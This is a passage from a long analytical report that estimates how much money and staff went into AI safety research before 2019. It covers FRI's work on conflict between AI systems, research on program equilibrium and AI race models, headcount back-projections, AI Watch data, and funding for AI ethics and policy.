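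The gap in people was probably smaller than the gap in money. MIRI's spending rose by $1.4m in 2018, but by late November it had added only two of the ten research staff it aimed to hire over two years. Some of the extra money went on eight workshops for computer scientists, a larger internship programme and office renovations. MIRI also raised the pay of employees who had previously asked for low salaries to keep its costs down. These raises made technical research look larger in budget comparisons, though the employees may have worked no more than before.

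## Who was paid to study conflict and cooperation between AI systems

Before 2019, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) probably came closest of any organisation to making conflict between AI systems its main subject. It planned to spend CHF 318,188 (about $0.32m) in 2018 on five to nine full-time-equivalent staff. But conflict between AI systems was only one item on its long list of research questions, so most of that money was probably for other work.

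A few theorists at MIRI and FHI also studied how programs or their makers compete and cooperate. So did many computer scientists outside the safety community, and counting them makes the total many times larger.

### The Foundational Research Institute

FRI was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Berlin charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their time and money. EAF also raised money for other charities, supported local groups in German-speaking countries and ran a project on the suffering of wild animals. EAF's provisional 2018 budget was CHF 953,679, a third of which was allotted to FRI. The four project budgets add up to the total, so FRI's third presumably includes its part of the cost of EAF's shared office and operations staff.

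FRI wanted to prevent "s-risks", its term for futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. Conflict between AI systems was relevant because a powerful system might threaten to cause suffering in order to get its way, and then carry out the threat. EAF listed six research topics for FRI in 2018.

| Planned topic | Connection with conflict between AI systems |
|---|---|
| Ethics, including the ethics of creating new lives | None |
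| What people in fact believe about such questions | None |
| Types of s-risk and which to tackle first | Indirect |
| Decision theory, including which theory an AI should follow | Possible |
| Cooperation with similar reasoners in other universes | Possible, but remote |
| Worst-case AI safety | Direct, for one of its two questions |

Only one of the 15 questions EAF listed mentions conflict. It is about how to reduce the risk of superintelligent AIs "causing suffering in conflict situations". If each topic received an equal share of the budget, worst-case AI safety got CHF 53,000 and the conflict question got half of that, or about CHF 27,000. Adding decision theory and cooperation across universes to worst-case AI safety brings the total to CHF 159,000, half of FRI's budget. The full CHF 318,188 is therefore a generous upper bound on what FRI planned to spend on AI conflict.

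FRI's publications suggest a share between these figures. *Our plans for 2019* (Torges and Vollmer, 2018) lists five notable publications from the previous year, two of them about conflict or cooperation between AI systems. These were Caspar Oesterheld's paper on programs that can read each other's code and Tobias Baumann's essay on "surrogate goals". Baumann proposed giving an AI system an extra goal that hardly matters to anyone else, such as preventing the manufacture of some useless object. A blackmailer would then threaten to make the object rather than to hurt people, and carrying out the threat would do little harm. Applying the two-fifths share to FRI's planned budget gives CHF 127,000 for this work, assuming every publication cost the same.

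FRI had done even less on the subject in 2017. Its publications from that year named in the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* covered the ethics of suffering, how quickly superintelligence could arrive, ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and cooperation across universes. None was mainly about conflict between AI systems.

### What FRI actually spent

FRI began in 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, according to the *Transparency* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, the charity that FRI later became. Its spending then grew quickly.

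| Year | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---:|---|
| 2013 | 0 | Spending |
| 2014 | $28,422 | Spending |
| 2015 | CHF 72,261 | Spending |
| 2016 | CHF 245,154 | Spending |
| 2018 | CHF 318,188 | Provisional budget |

The 2016 figure comes from the Foundational Research Institute's *Annual Financial Statement 2016*. FRI received CHF 565,148 in donations that year and spent less than half of it, so using its income to measure its research would more than double the true figure. Payroll was CHF 105,020, or 43% of spending. Travel and accommodation cost another CHF 55,675, a lot for an organisation of that size.

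For 2018 only the plan is available. EAF stopped recording expenses by project that year because its staff increasingly worked across projects, according to its fundraising review (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2019). Actual spending and staffing could be far from the plan. EAF budgeted CHF 229,664 and three to four FTE for fundraising in 2018, but later estimated in the same review that this work had cost $171,263 and taken 1.5 FTE. Some of the time saved may have gone into research, in which case FRI spent more than planned.

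FRI also looks much larger when measured by staff than by budget. Its budget works out to between CHF 35,000 and CHF 64,000 per FTE, including overheads. Based on Farquhar's cost estimates, all of FRI cost about as much as one safety researcher at DeepMind.

### Plans for 2019 and a new fund

By late 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was moving towards work on AI conflict. Torges and Vollmer budgeted $925,000 for 2019, with 12 expected full-time-equivalent staff. They particularly wanted progress in two areas, "preventing conflicts involving AI systems" and understanding how different approaches to AI alignment might fail. When a reader asked what set EAF's research apart, the foundation replied that its philosophical outlook led in practice to a particular focus on conflict involving AI systems (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2018).

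The $925,000 was for 2019, not earlier work, and it covered everything the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) did, including fundraising and making grants. EAF had not yet settled on the new direction either. It wrote a year later that it had still been substantially uncertain about its strategic goals at the end of 2018, and that its research in 2019 had mainly concerned s-risks from AI conflict. Open Philanthropy's two-year, $1m grant to EAF dates from July 2019, so it also falls outside the period.

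The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) also started a fund in 2018 to pay outside researchers. According to EAF's *Launching the EAF Fund*, the fund had made two grants by late November and had $68,638 left. One was a $26,000 grant to the research charity Rethink Priorities for surveys of people's ethical views and attitudes to wild animals. These surveys had no direct connection with AI conflict.

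The other grant gave $27,450 to a philosophy doctoral student at the University of North Carolina who was studying coordination between AI systems, especially "acausal trade". This is the idea that two parties who cannot communicate might still cooperate, because each can predict how the other reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, a later list of the same fund's grants, notes that only a handful of people had done scholarly work on such interactions.

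The grant is the clearest case before 2019 of a donor paying someone specifically to study cooperation between AI systems. It freed the student from teaching for a year, which doubled his research hours and so added about half an FTE. EAF paid it on 27 November 2018. If the money was spent evenly, only about $2,600 of it covered work done by the end of December, which amounts to less than one month of one person's time.

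EAF expected the fund to give away between $400,000 and $1.5m in its first year. The fund awarded only $221,306 in its first application round and still had $600,000 at the end of 2019, partly because EAF had failed to hire someone to help with grants. A shortage of donations therefore does not explain why so little money reached researchers.

### Programs that read each other's code

MIRI's research on program equilibrium is a borderline case. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing, they may cooperate instead. For instance, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. But it would then betray a program that does the same thing with one line in a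 different place.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which was connected with MIRI, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues found a less fragile rule. Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Otherwise it betrays. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement.

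If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" has a proof, each FairBot will find that proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. This meets the condition of the theorem, so a proof does exist and both programs cooperate. Two FairBots written by different people can cooperate this way even if their code looks quite different.

This version assumes unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch's 2016 paper extended the result to programs with limited computing power. Oesterheld's 2018 paper avoided proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent's move against it and copies that move. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is one in ten, the chain of simulations ends after ten steps on average.

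It is hard to say how much paid work these results took. The 2014 paper has six authors, several of whom had jobs or studies elsewhere. If each spent a month on it, the paper took half an FTE, all of it before 2015. Oesterheld wrote his paper alone. If it took him half of 2018, it would have cost between CHF 18,000 and CHF 32,000 based on FRI's average costs, an amount already included in FRI's budget.

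MIRI's own contribution in 2018 is the hardest to estimate. That November, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, so a lack of papers on cooperation between programs doesn't mean that nobody there was working on it. Its public agenda was mainly about the foundations of agency. One full-time researcher on cooperation seems a reasonable guess, but anywhere from zero to three would fit what MIRI made public.

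This research also may not prevent conflict, because real AI systems may be unable to show each other their code, or to prove that the code they show is the code they run. Supporters can reply that software is easier to inspect than a human mind, so AI systems might be able to make promises believable in ways that people can't. EAF later took this possibility seriously enough to put program equilibrium in its research agenda.

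### A model of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote *Racing to the Precipice* as an FHI technical report in 2013, and a journal published it in 2016. The paper models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other.

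Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, the other team can win only by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *d* to that team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The team behind will therefore choose the lower level of care whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep *s* at or below *d*/*e* to stay in front.

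With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's care is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity raises the leader's care to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. In the paper's model, extra teams can also increase the danger. Information about the teams' skills can increase it too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to hurry.

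The paper could count as either governance or multi-agent safety work, and it probably took very little paid time. If its three authors each spent a month on it, the total would be a quarter of an FTE, or about £14,000 at FHI's 2016 average cost of £55,000 per person. None of this time or money belongs in a count for 2018.

In 2019 four people asked EAF's fund for $75,000 to extend the model with computer simulations, which gives some idea of what a follow-up would cost. The fund wanted more research on cooperation, but it gave them only $20,000, mainly as an investment in their careers. One evaluator tentatively doubted that such simulations could be much use yet for understanding AI races.

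### Research that nobody called safety

Meanwhile, companies and universities were studying conflict between learning programs for other reasons. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and four colleagues at DeepMind built two simple video games that pairs of programs learned to play by trial and error. In one game, the programs collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other player. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to shoot when apples were scarce. In the other game, two "wolves" hunted prey, and both earned a reward if they were close together when one caught it.

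The researchers then varied the size of the programs' neural networks. Larger networks learned to be more aggressive in the apple game, where aiming the beam was the harder skill to learn, and more cooperative in the hunting game, where coordinating with a partner was harder. Greater ability therefore made the programs better at whichever strategy was more complicated, which suggests that smarter AI systems may not naturally get along.

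*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Jakob Foerster and five colleagues at OpenAI and several universities, describes a learning program that takes into account that its opponent is learning too. An ordinary learning program adjusts itself as though its opponent will stay the same. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two programs' settings and *V*₁ is the first program's expected reward, an ordinary program tries to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), while the new one tries to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make in its own interest.

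In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners ended up betraying each other. Pairs using the new method cooperated. They learned something like tit for tat, in which each player repeats the other's last move, because each program accounted for how its own behaviour affected what the other learned.

Both papers are close to what the safety community later asked for, though neither was written to reduce catastrophic risk. EAF's agenda for 2020 included getting deep reinforcement learners, the kind of program studied in both papers, to solve social dilemmas.

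Counting the two papers has a large effect. If the five DeepMind researchers each spent a quarter of a year on their paper, it took 1.25 FTE. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 a year per company researcher, it cost $375,000, more than FRI's planned budget for 2018. The OpenAI paper has six authors, so on the same assumption it took another 1.5 FTE. That would cost up to $450,000, but probably less because some of the authors were at universities. Open Philanthropy's general support for OpenAI may have paid for a small part of that, so safety money can't be completely separated from other money.

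These two papers came out of an academic field that has held its own annual conference, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, since 2002. Its researchers study auctions, negotiation, voting and teams of robots, among other topics. Only some of this work is about preventing harm, and much of it concerns programs far too weak to cause a catastrophe.

The field and the safety community overlap in places. Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan, for example, is one of FLI's grantees. In 2021 EAF's fund gave the university $251,060 for two years of his research on programs that bargain. The money was to cover some of Wellman's time, part of a senior research scientist's time, one graduate student, travel and computing. The grant came well after 2018, but it gives a rough idea of what a small academic project in this area costs, about $126,000 a year.

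### Three estimates for 2018

A low, a middle and a high estimate follow from three different rules about what to include.

The low estimate counts only work whose employer or donor named the study of conflict or cooperation between advanced AI systems as its specific purpose. It includes a twelfth of FRI's planned budget and staff for its one question on conflict, or about $27,000 and 0.4 to 0.75 FTE. The student's grant adds $2,600 and about 0.05 FTE, bringing the total to roughly $30,000.

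The middle estimate includes work that the AI safety community paid for and that dealt with conflict or cooperation between AI systems or between the people who build them.

| Included in the middle estimate | FTE | Money |
|---|---:|---:|
| FRI, at two-fifths of its plan | 2.0–3.6 | $0.13m |
| FLI's multi-agent projects | 4.0–5.2 | $0.24m–$0.31m |
| MIRI, one researcher (assumed) | 1 | $0.15m |
| FHI, one researcher on races (assumed) | 1 | $0.07m |
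| Total, with the student's grant | 8–11 | $0.6m–$0.7m |

The FLI row combines the last of the 2015 awards with four months of the 2018 awards. The lower figure spreads the 2015 awards evenly over three years, and the higher one uses Farquhar's schedule. At $60,000 per person a year, the row pays for four or five people, a generous estimate given Open Philanthropy's doubts about that sum. The costs per person at MIRI and FHI are assumptions as well. The FHI researcher is already in the GovAI estimate, so adding the multi-agent and governance totals would count that person twice.

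The middle estimate leaves out Open Philanthropy's awards to Robin Hanson and Noam Brown, which would add about $0.1m.

The high estimate covers all research on how AI programs compete or cooperate, no matter who paid for it or why. No census of these researchers exists, so the figure only illustrates scale. It assumes 100 academic groups worldwide, each with 1.5 FTE funded at the rate of the Michigan grant ($12.6m and 150 FTE in total), and 20 company researchers at $300,000 each ($6m and 20 FTE). Adding the middle estimate gives about $19m and 180 FTE, with a slight overlap because some FLI money went to academic groups of this kind.

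| Estimate | What counts | FTE | Money |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Low | Conflict or cooperation between advanced AI systems was the specific purpose | 0.5–0.8 | $0.03m |
| Middle | The safety community paid, and conflict or cooperation was the subject | 8–11 | $0.6m–$0.7m |
| High | Any research on competing or cooperating programs | About 180 | About $19m |

The middle figure is at least 20 times the low one, and the high figure is roughly 30 times the middle one. Better records would change each figure much less than moving from one rule to the next does. If FRI spent twice what it planned, the low estimate rises to $0.06m and the middle one rises by $0.13m. Without the two assumed researchers at MIRI and FHI, the middle estimate falls to about $0.4m. Halving or doubling the assumed numbers of academic groups and company researchers gives a high estimate of $10m or $38m.

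The middle estimate is the best of the three for comparison with the safety community's spending on single-agent alignment, because Farquhar's figures for alignment also depend on whether people saw the work as AI safety. A consistent comparison using the high estimate would also have to count every researcher who was trying to make one program more reliable for ordinary commercial or scientific reasons, which would add a great many people to the single-agent side.

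## Headcounts of the whole field

Headcounts avoid the distortion that company salaries cause in budgets, but most figures people now quote for the years before 2019 are guesses made later. The most useful count from the time, in Farquhar's post for AI Impacts, covers the end of 2016.

### Counting people at the end of 2016

Farquhar counted seven research fellows at MIRI, the largest technical group. He put the company teams at 3 to 4 full-time equivalents at DeepMind, 1 to 1.5 at OpenAI and 0.5 at Google Brain, which brings the total for the four groups to about 12 or 13 people.

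Several key researchers had recently left MIRI, FLI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI, so the company teams grew partly by hiring from the non-profits. Counting new hires without subtracting departures would therefore exaggerate the field's growth.

Farquhar gave only budgets for universities and most strategy groups. The table below converts those budgets into headcounts, assuming that each grant-funded researcher cost $60,000 a year and each person at CSER cost £55,000, the average at FHI. FHI's own figures come from its 2016 review and exclude associates whom it probably paid little or nothing.

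| Group | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---:|---:|
| MIRI | 7 | – |
| DeepMind | 3–4 | – |
| OpenAI and Google Brain | 1.5–2 | – |
| FHI | 2–4 | 6–9 |
| Grant-funded researchers, mostly at universities | 20 | 5 |
| GCRI, beyond its FLI grant | – | 1–2 |
| CSER | – | 0–7 |
| Total | 34–37 | 12–23 |

On these figures, the field had between 1.5 and 3 technical people for each non-technical one. The grant-funded row is the least reliable. If each researcher cost $120,000 instead of $60,000, the technical total would fall to between 24 and 27, and the ratio would be between 1.1 and 2.8. The non-technical column also includes FHI's macrostrategy staff. Counting only the two FHI employees who clearly worked on governance raises the ratio to between 2 and 5.

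Later recollections are broadly consistent with the technical total. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, wrote in 2022 that there had been about 30 technical researchers in 2017, a figure he later said was off the top of his head. A researcher who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI that year. Vox put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50 in 2020. If both this figure and the table are right, the field grew slowly in the four years between them. It is at least as likely that the table includes too many people at universities, or that Vox left out part-time academics.

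### Working backwards from present staff

Back-projection estimates past staff numbers from present ones. Two estimates by the same author, published in 2022 and 2025, show how much the result depends on the growth assumption. Both start from a list of organisations, with each one's founding year and current number of researchers. The author took the numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and described the later ones as intuitive guesses.

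The 2022 estimate assumes that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero at its founding. (The author later described the starting point as one person, which makes little difference.) If an organisation began in year *f* and had *N* researchers in 2022, its number in year *t* was

*N* × (*t* − *f*) / (2022 − *f*).

The list gives DeepMind 20 researchers and a founding year of 2012. For 2016 this gives 20 × 4/10, or eight people. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and correcting the date raises the result to ten.

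The 2025 estimate applies an organisation's current number to every year since its founding. DeepMind had 30 safety researchers on the 2025 list, so the estimate for DeepMind is also 30 in both 2016 and 2010, when the company had just started. Farquhar's figure of three to four is far lower, and even that describes the very end of 2016, after most of them had arrived.

| Organisation in 2016 | Farquhar | Straight line (2022 list) | Current number (2025 list) |
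|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 3–4 | 8 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 1–1.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 11–12.5 | 19 | 55 |

The straight line overstates these three groups by more than half, and the constant number makes them four to five times too large. Part of the straight line's error arises because the 2022 growth model used an old figure of 15 researchers for MIRI, which the same article's main table had already cut to ten. With ten, the line gives seven for 2016, the same as Farquhar's count.

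The constant-number rule gives 108 people for the whole technical field in 2016. One reader noticed that the estimate for that year had risen from under 50 in the earlier article to over 100 in the later one. He suspected that the author kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and that the current total might therefore also be too low. The author attributed the increase to a longer list of organisations and the new growth rule.

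Under the straight-line rule, the published 2022 list gives 25 people for 2016 and the published 2025 list gives 25 or 26. The longer list therefore adds almost nobody in 2016. Nearly all of the increase to 108 comes from the new rule, so the increase doesn't show that the field had researchers the earlier count had missed.

A researcher who remembered 2015 objected to the estimate of about 50 people for that year. The author accepted much of the objection, agreeing that the estimate was too high and naming DeepMind as an example. The author also said that straight-line growth was perhaps more realistic, although it would be wrong for organisations that grew quickly and then levelled off.

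The constant-number rule also hides growth inside organisations. When DeepMind hires someone, the model adds that person to every year since 2010, so the field appears to grow only when a new organisation opens. This may partly explain why the estimated growth rate for technical researchers fell from 28% a year in the 2022 article to 21% in the 2025 one. One commenter compared the lower rate with the growth of AI companies and suggested that safety research was growing more slowly than work on making AI more capable. That may be true, but this model is poor evidence for it.

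Errors in present staff numbers also carry over into the past. The list gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI ten technical full-time equivalents in 2025, but an employee said it had about 18. Correcting the entry would also add eight people to the count for 2016, the year the centre opened. The list also has a separate entry for Owain Evans's research group from 2016, although he was then at FHI, which has its own entry.

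Neither list includes most of the university researchers whom FLI funded. The straight-line total of 25 is not far below the table's 34 to 37 partly by luck, because its overcount of people at DeepMind and MIRI offsets some of its undercount at universities.

### Does the ratio survive?

The ratio of technical to non-technical staff can be more reliable than the headcounts themselves, because if back-projection doubled both, the ratio would stay the same. The 2022 article applied its growth model only to technical groups, but the same calculation works for non-technical groups, using founding years from the 2025 list.

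| Year | Straight line: technical | Non-technical | Ratio | Current number: technical | Non-technical | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 25 | 9 | 2.9 | 108 | 84 | 1.3 |
| 2017 | 39 | 14 | 2.9 | 110 | 114 | 1.0 |
| 2018 | 54 | 20 | 2.7 | 134 | 182 | 0.7 |

The ratio of technical researchers to everyone else depends on the rule used. Under the straight-line rule, it is almost three to one throughout. Under the constant-number rule, technical researchers start slightly ahead but are well behind by 2018.

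The 2018 reversal depends heavily on organisations that started small and grew a lot. GovAI was founded in 2018 and had 40 people on the 2025 list, so the model counts 40 people there in 2018. Using the 6.5 full-time equivalents in GovAI's own report for that year raises the ratio from 0.7 to 0.9. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre with a broad interest in AI and society, adds another 25 non-technical people in every year from 2016. One of its staff said perhaps a quarter of them did work specifically relevant to governing very advanced AI.

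The straight-line ratio looks steadier, but it depends on how FHI is classified. Both lists count FHI entirely as technical research, even though it was the largest centre for AI strategy and only about a quarter of its researchers did technical work in 2016. Counting all of FHI as non-technical lowers the 2016 ratio from 2.9 to 1.3. The right figure is between the two, a range about as precise as the one from Farquhar's count and FHI's staff list.

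Back-projection gives a plainly wrong answer for multi-agent safety. The 2025 list has 11 people under "multi-agent alignment", in two groups, the older of which dates from 2022, so projecting backwards gives a count of zero before then. That count misses the people who were studying conflict between AI systems at the Foundational Research Institute in 2018, because the list puts the institute's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, under non-technical research.

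### What AI Watch records

Issa Rice started AI Watch, a database of people and organisations connected with AI safety, in October 2017, with funding from Vipul Naik of the Donations List Website. Contributors gather job start and end dates from old team pages, LinkedIn and similar sources, which should make back-projection unnecessary.

In the June 2024 version, Rice listed 9,061 positions, of which 8,928 (98.5%) had no recorded subject. Of the other 133, 49 were in technical research, one was in policy and one was in strategy. The rest were mostly general or background entries. The ratio of 49 technical positions to two in policy and strategy covers only the few labelled entries, so it is weak evidence that policy and strategy were neglected. Rice warned that the table would be useful only once more positions had labels.

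The yearly counts are more complete, and easier to misuse.

| Year | Positions that began | Positions that ended |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 257 | 63 |
| 2015 | 359 | 150 |
| 2016 | 627 | 218 |
| 2017 | 689 | 273 |
| 2018 | 841 | 388 |

The 2016 figure of 627 counts positions that began that year, so it leaves out someone who joined MIRI in 2014 and stayed, and may count someone who took two posts in 2016 twice. Subtracting departures from arrivals doesn't give a reliable headcount either, because 6,172 positions have no end date. Up to the end of 2018, the database has 3,990 recorded starts and 1,402 recorded ends, which would leave 2,588 positions still open, around 50 times the table's figure for the whole field in 2016.

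Many entries also have nothing to do with research. AI Watch includes office staff, advisers and board members, so the 64 people under the Future of Life Institute include the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda. At organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence, Rice tried to add only the safety staff, but added everyone when he could not tell who worked on safety. OpenAI therefore has 363 people on the list, more than any other organisation.

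The yearly totals probably include jobs outside AI safety. In June 2018 Rice expanded the project to cover other kinds of work on a sister site, Org Watch, which shares a database with AI Watch. The AI Watch page lists 2,064 names across 155 organisations, counting a person once for each organisation. That is less than a quarter of the 9,061 positions. Promotions could explain some of the gap, since one person can hold several posts at the same organisation, but an average of more than four each seems too many. If the same proportion applied in 2018, the 841 new positions would represent about 190 people joining organisations, many of them not researchers.

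80,000 Hours drew on AI Watch to estimate that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. The wide interval seems appropriate given how poor the data are.

### Classifying the 2018 entries by hand

The database is in the public domain, so anyone could label its entries. To get a headcount for 2018, a reader would first have to remove jobs outside AI safety, then merge each person's entries and drop advisers, office staff and people who had left. The hardest step would be finding out what the remaining people worked on. A "research fellow" at FHI could have worked on AI policy, biosecurity or the search for extraterrestrial life, so the reader would need to check publications or annual reports. The reader would then have to count each part-time worker as a fraction of a person.

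At ten minutes per entry, the 841 positions that began in 2018 would take 140 hours. Including the roughly 2,100 positions that began earlier and have no recorded end by the start of 2018 would bring the total to about 500 hours. Filtering out the Org Watch entries first might cut that to a little over 100 hours, but the reader would still have to find missing dates and former interns, whom most organisations leave off their team pages.

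A random sample would be quicker but would not help much with small categories. If a quarter of the researchers did governance work, a sample of 100 would usually put the share between about 16% and 34%. If 2% worked on multi-agent safety, a sample of that size would have a 13% chance of including none of them. It would be better to start with the organisations most likely to employ such people and check everyone there.

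For example, Rice lists six people at the Foundational Research Institute across all years: Brian Tomasik, Max Daniel, Caspar Oesterheld, Lukas Gloor, Tobias Baumann and Kaj Sotala. Three of them also appear under the institute's parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, so adding the two lists would count them twice. Anyone counting these six would also have to decide how much of each person's time went to conflict between AI systems rather than to ethics or other causes of suffering.

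The site also lists 15 technical research agendas, with the people behind each one. None is mainly about preventing conflict between AI systems. In one, called debate, two systems argue so that a person can judge their answers, but its purpose is to help people supervise AI. The list is informal and fairly short, so it is weak evidence of neglect, though it is consistent with what critics say about technical research.

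### Papers as a check

Papers are easier to classify than people, because most have an abstract. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel (2020) compiled a public library of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society on a very large scale. They tried to include every formal paper since 2016 from 17 organisations with a safety focus, about 360 items. The organisations include FHI, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

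The papers fall into two categories, technical safety and "meta safety", which includes governance, strategy and forecasting. There is no multi-agent category. Decision theory counts as technical safety, so Oesterheld's paper on programs that read each other's code would probably go there, while a model of a race between developers would fit better under meta safety. Getting a multi-agent total would mean reading the abstracts. At five minutes each, all 360 would take 30 hours, far less than classifying the jobs in AI Watch.

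The library would suit a count of the safety community's work, because Riedel and Deibel excluded papers that researchers would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI. DeepMind's study of programs competing for apples might well be excluded on those grounds. This is difficult to judge, and one researcher complained that the selection favoured well-known organisations. The library included a paper by Dan Hendrycks with co-authors at DeepMind, but initially left out another of his papers from the same year that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations.

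Paper counts would also be a poor substitute for headcounts. Formal technical papers from the safety organisations fell 32%, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. With other organisations included, the count fell only 11%, from 92 to 82. It is hard to believe that a third of the technical researchers at safety organisations stopped work in one year. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop, but suggested the pandemic, missing papers and a move towards blog posts as possible causes.

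The library's dates can also mislead, because it uses the year a paper first appeared until a journal or conference publishes it, and then switches to the publication year. *Racing to the Precipice*, which FHI released in 2013 and a journal published in 2016, would therefore count as work from 2016. For 2016 to 2018, the library could still show roughly what share of formal papers dealt with several AI systems, but not what share of researchers worked on the subject.

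## Money for AI ethics and policy outside the safety community

Many people worked on AI policy before 2019 without describing their work as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. Farquhar's estimate for AI Impacts leaves out near-term AI policy, though he noted that many people outside the safety community were moving into it and had so far produced relatively little. Between December 2015 and January 2017, donors announced four large commitments to AI ethics and policy. They total nearly $70m, counting what the Partnership on AI had raised by the end of 2018.

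### The four commitments

The largest source of money for AI ethics and policy outside the safety community was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which began in January 2017 with $27m. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, each committed $10m. The Knight Foundation committed $5m, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1m each. The donors wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and others to shape AI alongside engineers.

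The Miami Foundation held this fund, which supported several organisations. Farquhar, writing a month later, mistakenly called it a $27m centre at the MIT Media Lab with unspecified plans. Omidyar Network (2017) announced the first awards, worth $7.6m, that July. The Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, received $5.9m of this, and seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7m.

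The donors set no public end date. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* says only that the first year would be "experimental and iterative". Hewlett Foundation's *The Miami Foundation* gives a 12-month term, but only for Hewlett's own $1m. At $7.6m in awards a year, the fund's $27m would have lasted about three and a half years. A term of three to five years is therefore a reasonable guess, which works out to $5.4m to $9.0m a year.

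The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave Cambridge £10m, then just over $15m, over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*). That is £1m a year, or about $1.3m after the pound fell in 2016. The University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* describes the centre's purpose as exploring the opportunities and challenges of AI in the short and long term.

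This centre was only partly outside the safety community. Its founders developed the proposal at CSER, and Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell led its branches at Oxford and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was CSER's executive director, put long-term AI safety at the centre's core but gave the centre a remit that was broader than CSER's AI work and included near-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

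Carnegie Mellon University received $10m from the law firm K&L Gates in November 2016. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Receives $10 Million From K&L Gates To Study Ethical Issues* (2016) lists a senior and a junior professorship, three doctoral fellowships, a conference every two years, undergraduate scholarships and a prize for a graduating student. The professorships and fellowships were for the study of ethics and computing, but the scholarships and the prize rewarded general achievement. The university's joint release with the firm, *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016), says that "most of the gift" would support work on the ethics and policy of AI and other computing.

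The gift was an endowment, which a university normally invests, spending the returns indefinitely. At a typical rate of 4% to 5%, $10m provides $0.4m to $0.5m a year. Spreading the gift over three or five years, like an ordinary grant, would overstate the annual funding several times over.

The Partnership on AI began in September 2016 without announcing a budget. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it to improve public understanding of AI and recommend good practice on subjects such as fairness, privacy, transparency and reliability (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). The Partnership says on its website that these companies and Apple initially supported it with multi-year grants, but it does not give the amounts.

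ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* collects the Partnership's tax filings, which fill most of this gap. The Partnership took in $7.5m in 2017 and $10.2m in 2018, but spent $0.8m and $3.0m respectively. It had $13.9m in net assets at the end of 2018. Measuring its work by income rather than spending would overstate its activity over the two years more than fourfold.

### Yearly spending

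The table below spreads the first three commitments over their actual or assumed terms and uses the Partnership's actual spending.

| Commitment | Basis | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27m over three to five years (assumed) | $5.4m–$9.0m | $5.4m–$9.0m |
| Leverhulme Centre | £10m over ten years | $1.3m | $1.3m |
| Carnegie Mellon | 4–5% of $10m | $0.4m–$0.5m | $0.4m–$0.5m |
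| Partnership on AI | Tax filings | $0.8m | $3.0m |
| Total | | $7.9m–$11.6m | $10.1m–$13.8m |

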